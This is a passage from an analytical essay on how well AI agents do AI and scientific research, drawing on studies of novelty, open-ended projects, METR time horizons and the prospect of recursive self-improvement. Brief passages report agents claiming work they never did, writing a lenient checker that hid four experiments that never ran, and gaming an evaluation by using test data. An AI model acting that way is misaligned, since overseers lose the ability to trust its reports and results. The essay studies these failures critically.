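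Instructions can make an even larger difference. The instructions that Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini raised its success rate on AppWorld's harder tasks by about 18 points, and skill files raised the average in *SkillsBench* by about 17. A researcher who tested these agents without such help would have measured how well they work unaided, but not the best they could do. Elicitation is researchers' term for trying to get a model's best performance.

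The required format can lower scores too. In the benchmark review, Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular structure, which a model can get wrong even when it has the right answer. They recommend testing that skill separately and letting models try again.

How much help a test should give a model depends on what people want to learn from the test. A hospital with its own engineers can write detailed instructions and connect a model to its records, so a score obtained with careful elicitation is a fair guide to what the hospital could achieve. Someone typing symptoms into a chatbot has no such support, and the Oxford participants did much worse than the models did alone.

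### How to test application directly

A test of application would pair a question about a fact with a task that requires using it. For the rule about test data, the question would be which rows an analyst may use to choose columns. The task would be to use a table with 200 rows and 10,000 columns to write a program that predicts the outcome for new patients. Researchers would run the two in separate sessions, because the question would otherwise remind the agent of the rule. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend testing outside knowledge separately before any benchmark that requires it, so that a model that lacks the knowledge isn't counted as failing at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

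The task would contain no cues, so it wouldn't mention test data or leakage, ask whether anything could go wrong, or offer a list of methods to choose from. The agent would write its own program, run it, and report how accurate it expects the predictions to be.

Researchers would then score the program by running it on patients whose records the agent never had. As in scikit-learn's example, a large difference between the reported and true accuracy would reveal the mistake without anyone reading the code. This works only for facts that affect the result, so an item about scaling columns would usually not reveal a mistake.

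Some agents would fail for other reasons, such as not being able to handle so large a table. Researchers could identify these agents by rerunning the task with the rule in the prompt and an explanation of how it applies to choosing columns. An agent that still fails probably lacks some other skill. The test would also need many facts, because even with 100 correctly stated facts, an application gap of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

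The audits of SWE-bench suggest two more precautions. The tasks should be new and private, so that no model can answer from memory, and several experts should check that the scoring accepts every correct solution. Even then, the scoring will miss some faults, such as code that works but that nobody else can maintain. Experts could look for these by reviewing a sample of the work without knowing who or what produced it. METR's maintainers show why that sample should include work by people.

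## Using knowledge of AI to build better AI systems

Language models can explain machine learning well. A model might suggest a larger network, better training images, or averaging the predictions of several networks when asked how to improve a program that recognises birds in photographs. If an agent could also choose well among such options and carry them out, AI developers could hand over much of their work, and each new model might help build a better one.

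In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this. They picked six standard problems, including recognising bird species, labelling the emotions in short texts and forecasting the weather. For each problem, they collected the published methods (327 across all six) and the best published score. Six agents then tackled every problem twice, once with the published papers and code in a folder and once without, for a total of 72 runs. In each run, an agent had up to 24 hours and could submit up to ten methods for scoring. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Chinese models, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2.

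### How far a design is from human work

A score measures how well a method works but not whether its design is new. Comparing the code doesn't show this either, because two programmers can write the same method very differently. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the methods for each problem into modules, which are the main steps that turn data into predictions. For each module, they listed the options that human authors had used. They call the result a design space. Language models drafted it and human experts corrected it. A method's coordinate in this space is its list of choices.

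Suppose the bird problem has three modules and people have published two methods.

| Method | Preparing the photo | Network | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human method 1 | Use the whole photo | Type A | From one network |
| Human method 2 | Crop to the bird | Type B | Average of several |
| Agent's method | Crop to the bird | Type B | From one network |

The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. The agent's method differs from human method 1 in two modules and from human method 2 in one. Its distance from human work as a whole is the smallest of these numbers:

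d(agent, humans) = min(2, 1) = 1

Human authors had already made each of the agent's three choices, but none had combined them this way. If the agent had instead averaged several networks, as in method 2, but cropped the photo in a way nobody had published, the experts would have added that crop as a new option, and the distance would again be 1. So a distance of 1 can mean a new combination of old parts or one new part. A method that doesn't fit the modules at all counts as outside the design space.

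Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had the same coordinate as a human method, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in a single module. Only 3.2% fell outside the design space. Among the rest, human authors had already used 95.3% of the individual choices. The agents also tended to repeat designs, with a median of 3.5 different coordinates per run.

An exact match doesn't mean an agent copied anyone. Coordinates leave out settings and small differences in code, so two methods with the same coordinate can perform differently. Matches also become more likely as researchers collect more human papers for comparison.

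A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues don't report the same measurement for people. They give no distances between one human paper and the others, and because they built each design space from the human papers, those papers fit it almost automatically. Human researchers also combine known parts. If most of their new papers differ from an earlier one in at most one module, then it isn't unusual that 73.7% of agent designs do too. Someone could check this by comparing each human paper with those published before it, in a design space built only from those earlier papers. Without that comparison, we know that the agents mostly reused and recombined human choices, but not whether they did so more than people do.

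### Ten wins on three problems

The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 runs, on three of the six problems. Eight of those runs were on labelling emotions, one was on birds and one was on weather. On a fourth problem, all the agents came fairly close to the human record. They did much worse on the last two. On a forecasting problem, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the human record, and on predicting missing links in a network, the best agent scored 15.2% lower.

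Most of the wins were narrow. The best agent recognised 93.55% of the birds, against a record of 93.10%, and the wins on emotions ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points. The agents also saw a test score after each submission, and the published result is the best of up to ten. Roth found that trying several models on the test data and reporting the best can raise a score by about 4 points. The effect may be smaller here, and human authors may have done the same, but it could account for some of the wins.

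The successful methods were mostly conservative. In eight of the ten winning runs, a method that reached the record differed from a human one in at most two modules. The best method in every winning run averaged the predictions of several models, a textbook way to gain a little accuracy. None of the 23 methods outside the design space ranked in the top quarter for its problem, though about six would be expected to by chance. The best method for weather was less conservative, differing from the nearest human one in three modules.

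How far an agent's designs depart from human ones seems to depend on more than its model's knowledge. Codex and MLEvolve, a system built for machine-learning research, both ran on GPT-5.5. Codex, like the other general agents, mostly stayed within one module of a human design, but MLEvolve did so only 16.4% of the time, and 57.2% of its methods were at least three modules away. MLEvolve also ranked at or near the bottom on average, so its more unusual designs didn't lead to better results.

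Yang and colleagues gave each agent a single V100, a graphics chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The people who set the records had no such limit, and an agent with 24 hours on an old chip has good reason to stick to familiar methods that need little computation. The agents in *Automating ML for Science* had eight much newer chips for 12 hours, and at least one beat the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks were recent, though, so fewer people had probably tried to beat the published scores.

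### Papers that the agents didn't open

Giving the agent the human papers and code made little difference. Yang and colleagues compared runs that were otherwise the same and found that the agent did better with this material in 20 cases, worse in 15 and equally well in one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. Five of the ten winning runs had the material.

But the agents opened only 5.4% of what they received. They looked at any of the three best human methods for their problem in only 8 of the 36 runs with papers. Five of the six agents could also search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of 60 runs. The comparison therefore measures the effect of making papers available, and provides very little evidence about whether reading them helps.

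The agents seem to have relied on what their models had learned in training, which could hold them back when the best methods are new. They fell furthest short on two problems whose records dated from 2025 and 2026, and the models may not have learned about the methods behind those records. But the records for emotions and weather were equally recent, and agents beat both. Failing to use these papers differs from overlooking information the agents had already received, because most of the papers were never in the text the agents were working from.

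### What went wrong in longer projects

In these experiments, someone else had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much less guidance. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and received the central question of one of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for GPUs. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built on. The agents had to write papers good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results.

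The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with ideas much like the original authors' own, then gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches to detecting changed data and rejected them all in the first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist.

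A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish this. The human reviewer made the same objection. Unlike the models that missed flaws until someone asked about them, the agent was given a correct criticism, but it responded to such criticism by adding caveats and keeping the conclusion. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewers never recommended accepting either paper. They may have recognised weak research, or they may reject everything, and it's unclear which because both papers were poor.

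The agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent instead spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it preferred. It also had most of the earlier agents' other problems.

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself rapidly. They could not test Claude Fable 5 on the projects because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Still, most of the reviewers' complaints were about badly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow, which are hard to explain as differences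 in taste.

The agents in *Automating ML for Science* had similar problems even though they had a score to improve. They left GPUs idle for long periods. An agent that found a helpful change in the first hour often spent the rest of the run adjusting settings around it. The agents also misjudged what was new. Claude repeatedly called a cosine learning-rate schedule a creative breakthrough, though it has been standard practice for years. The learning rate controls how far training changes a model's internal numbers at each step, and a cosine schedule lowers it along a smooth curve. Claude could probably have said that the schedule was standard if asked, but nobody tested this.

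The researchers wrote three skill files to counter these habits. One contained instructions to read widely and prefer bold ideas, another covered how to keep the GPUs busy, and the third made the agent stop every hour to ask itself questions such as whether it was "just tweaking hyperparameters" (adjusting settings). With the files, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%.

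A few very large gains account for much of Claude's average improvement, and its median improvement rose only from 5.6% to about 8.5%. The researchers wrote the files after studying what went wrong on these same benchmarks, so the files might help less on new ones.

One of the large gains came from a reminder. In a task about electricity grids, Claude without the files had reduced the error by 64.4%, partly by giving the error measure more weight in training. With the files, it recognised that this measure follows from Kirchhoff's laws, which describe how current flows in a circuit. It could therefore train directly on the physics, without examples of correct answers, and it reduced the error by 91.0%. Kirchhoff's laws are standard in introductory physics textbooks, so Claude had almost certainly learned them already.

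Agents can also be too easily satisfied with their own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, most in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, a scientist proposed a direction and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. The researchers' automated judge found breaches of the rules on honest reporting in 114 of them, such as claims of work the agent hadn't done or numbers that contradicted its records.

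GPT-6 Astra satisfied 83.6% of the scientists' conditions, but none of its papers satisfied all of them. This result sounds worse than it is, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. In the same way, an agent can get most steps right and still fail most long jobs. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so it may have favoured its own.

The researchers read the records of 64 runs themselves and found overly lenient checks in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of method at two sizes, but its launch program included only one size. Claude then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program. The checker showed 41 of 41 experiments as complete, although four planned ones had never started. If Claude had compared the results with its original plan, it would have found the four missing experiments.

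### Tasks with a clear score

Agents do much better when someone has decided what counts as success and a program can check it. The best-known measure of agents' progress on such tasks is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon may take much less than four hours to finish a task of that length.

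In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and the update added tasks that take people far longer.

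The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured as 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

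Equal multiples don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons on real work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures for internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on converting scores from a different index. But a large gap is plausible, since real tasks are messier and passing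 an automatic check isn't always enough. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected code that had passed its tests.

A pilot experiment also provides direct evidence that AI helps people build AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for further training a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment only compared the two models, so it doesn't show how much either helped relative to working without AI.

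METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Outsiders can't properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

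Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents found better methods than human experts did for training a small language model and for using weaker models to train stronger ones. These results are much stronger evidence that agents can do useful AI research than a good exam score would be. But in both cases people had set a fixed goal and a program scored the results, so the agents could try a method and see whether it worked.

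### Deciding which research is worth doing

Researchers usually have to choose a project before anyone can measure its results. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to choices like this, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

The AI reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected show how hard it can be to judge research even after it is done. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that the other AI reviewers criticised much more harshly. Both agents gave the favourable review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The harsher reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they mixed the most damaging ones with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. At least in these two projects,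 the agents had more trouble deciding which faults mattered than finding out about them.

METR's November report included two tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, one task asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Lee and colleagues cite Si and colleagues, who found that model-written research ideas seemed novel at first, but that most of this novelty disappeared once someone carried them out. A proposal can leave the difficult parts vague, and once researchers settle every detail, the result may turn out to be much like existing work. People's ideas can have the same problem, so the fairest test is to carry out ideas from both people and models and compare how far the ratings fall.

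### Patel's question

Some years ago, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models hadn't made any discoveries despite having memorised a vast amount from many different fields. Patel thought a person who knew that much would surely notice connections and make discoveries.

Some retrieval experiments suggest a reason why models of that time struggled to make discoveries. The models often couldn't combine two facts they knew unless they wrote out the steps, and a discovery may need many such combinations with nothing to prompt them. Another possible explanation was that models could only ever repeat and rearrange what people had written.

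Progress in mathematics ruled out the more pessimistic answer. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how quickly this happened. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In early 2026, they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried or that had similar solutions in print. Then an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these in 2000.

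In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI could solve such problems. He has little patience with people who now say they always expected it and will start worrying after the next milestone.

Patel thinks the models succeeded by doing what he had asked Amodei about. They search very persistently and connect ideas from neighbouring fields, which has produced hundreds of results that experts had failed to reach for decades. If he is right, the knowledge was usable all along, but earlier models lacked a way to use it.

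These results changed Patel's mind about how soon AI will surpass people. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument depends on AI research being more like proving theorems than it seems. Mathematicians want to understand things, so proofs alone give them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want methods that work, which they can check by measuring the results. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models use. Researchers had already discovered its most important component, attention, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.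 On this view, it hardly matters that the agents in *When AI Designs AI* mostly recombined human choices, because a good recombination can be a major advance.

Recombining known parts may well be enough, but finding the right combination is harder when checking is slow or unreliable. A computer can check a formal proof exactly and usually cheaply. Testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and a lot of money, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Scores can also mislead. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science*, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using test data to choose their settings. They stopped only after the researchers rebuilt the tasks and kept the test data out of reach. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other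 abilities might not have improved as fast.

Patel accepts that the proofs leave some abilities untested. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Problem without being able to do either. That is a fair point about how much such systems can achieve, but it doesn't show that they can do the rest of a researcher's job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models are less productive at work because they lack basic abilities to learn.

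Mathematicians had already picked the Navier–Stokes problem, stated it precisely and agreed on what would count as a solution, so the model didn't have to make those decisions. It also couldn't declare success early, because an incomplete proof would have failed the check. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to make more of these decisions themselves, such as what evidence would answer the question and when to start again, and they did worst at these decisions. When an experiment is badly chosen, the program still runs and the paper still looks finished, so it may take an expert to see that the answer is worth very little.
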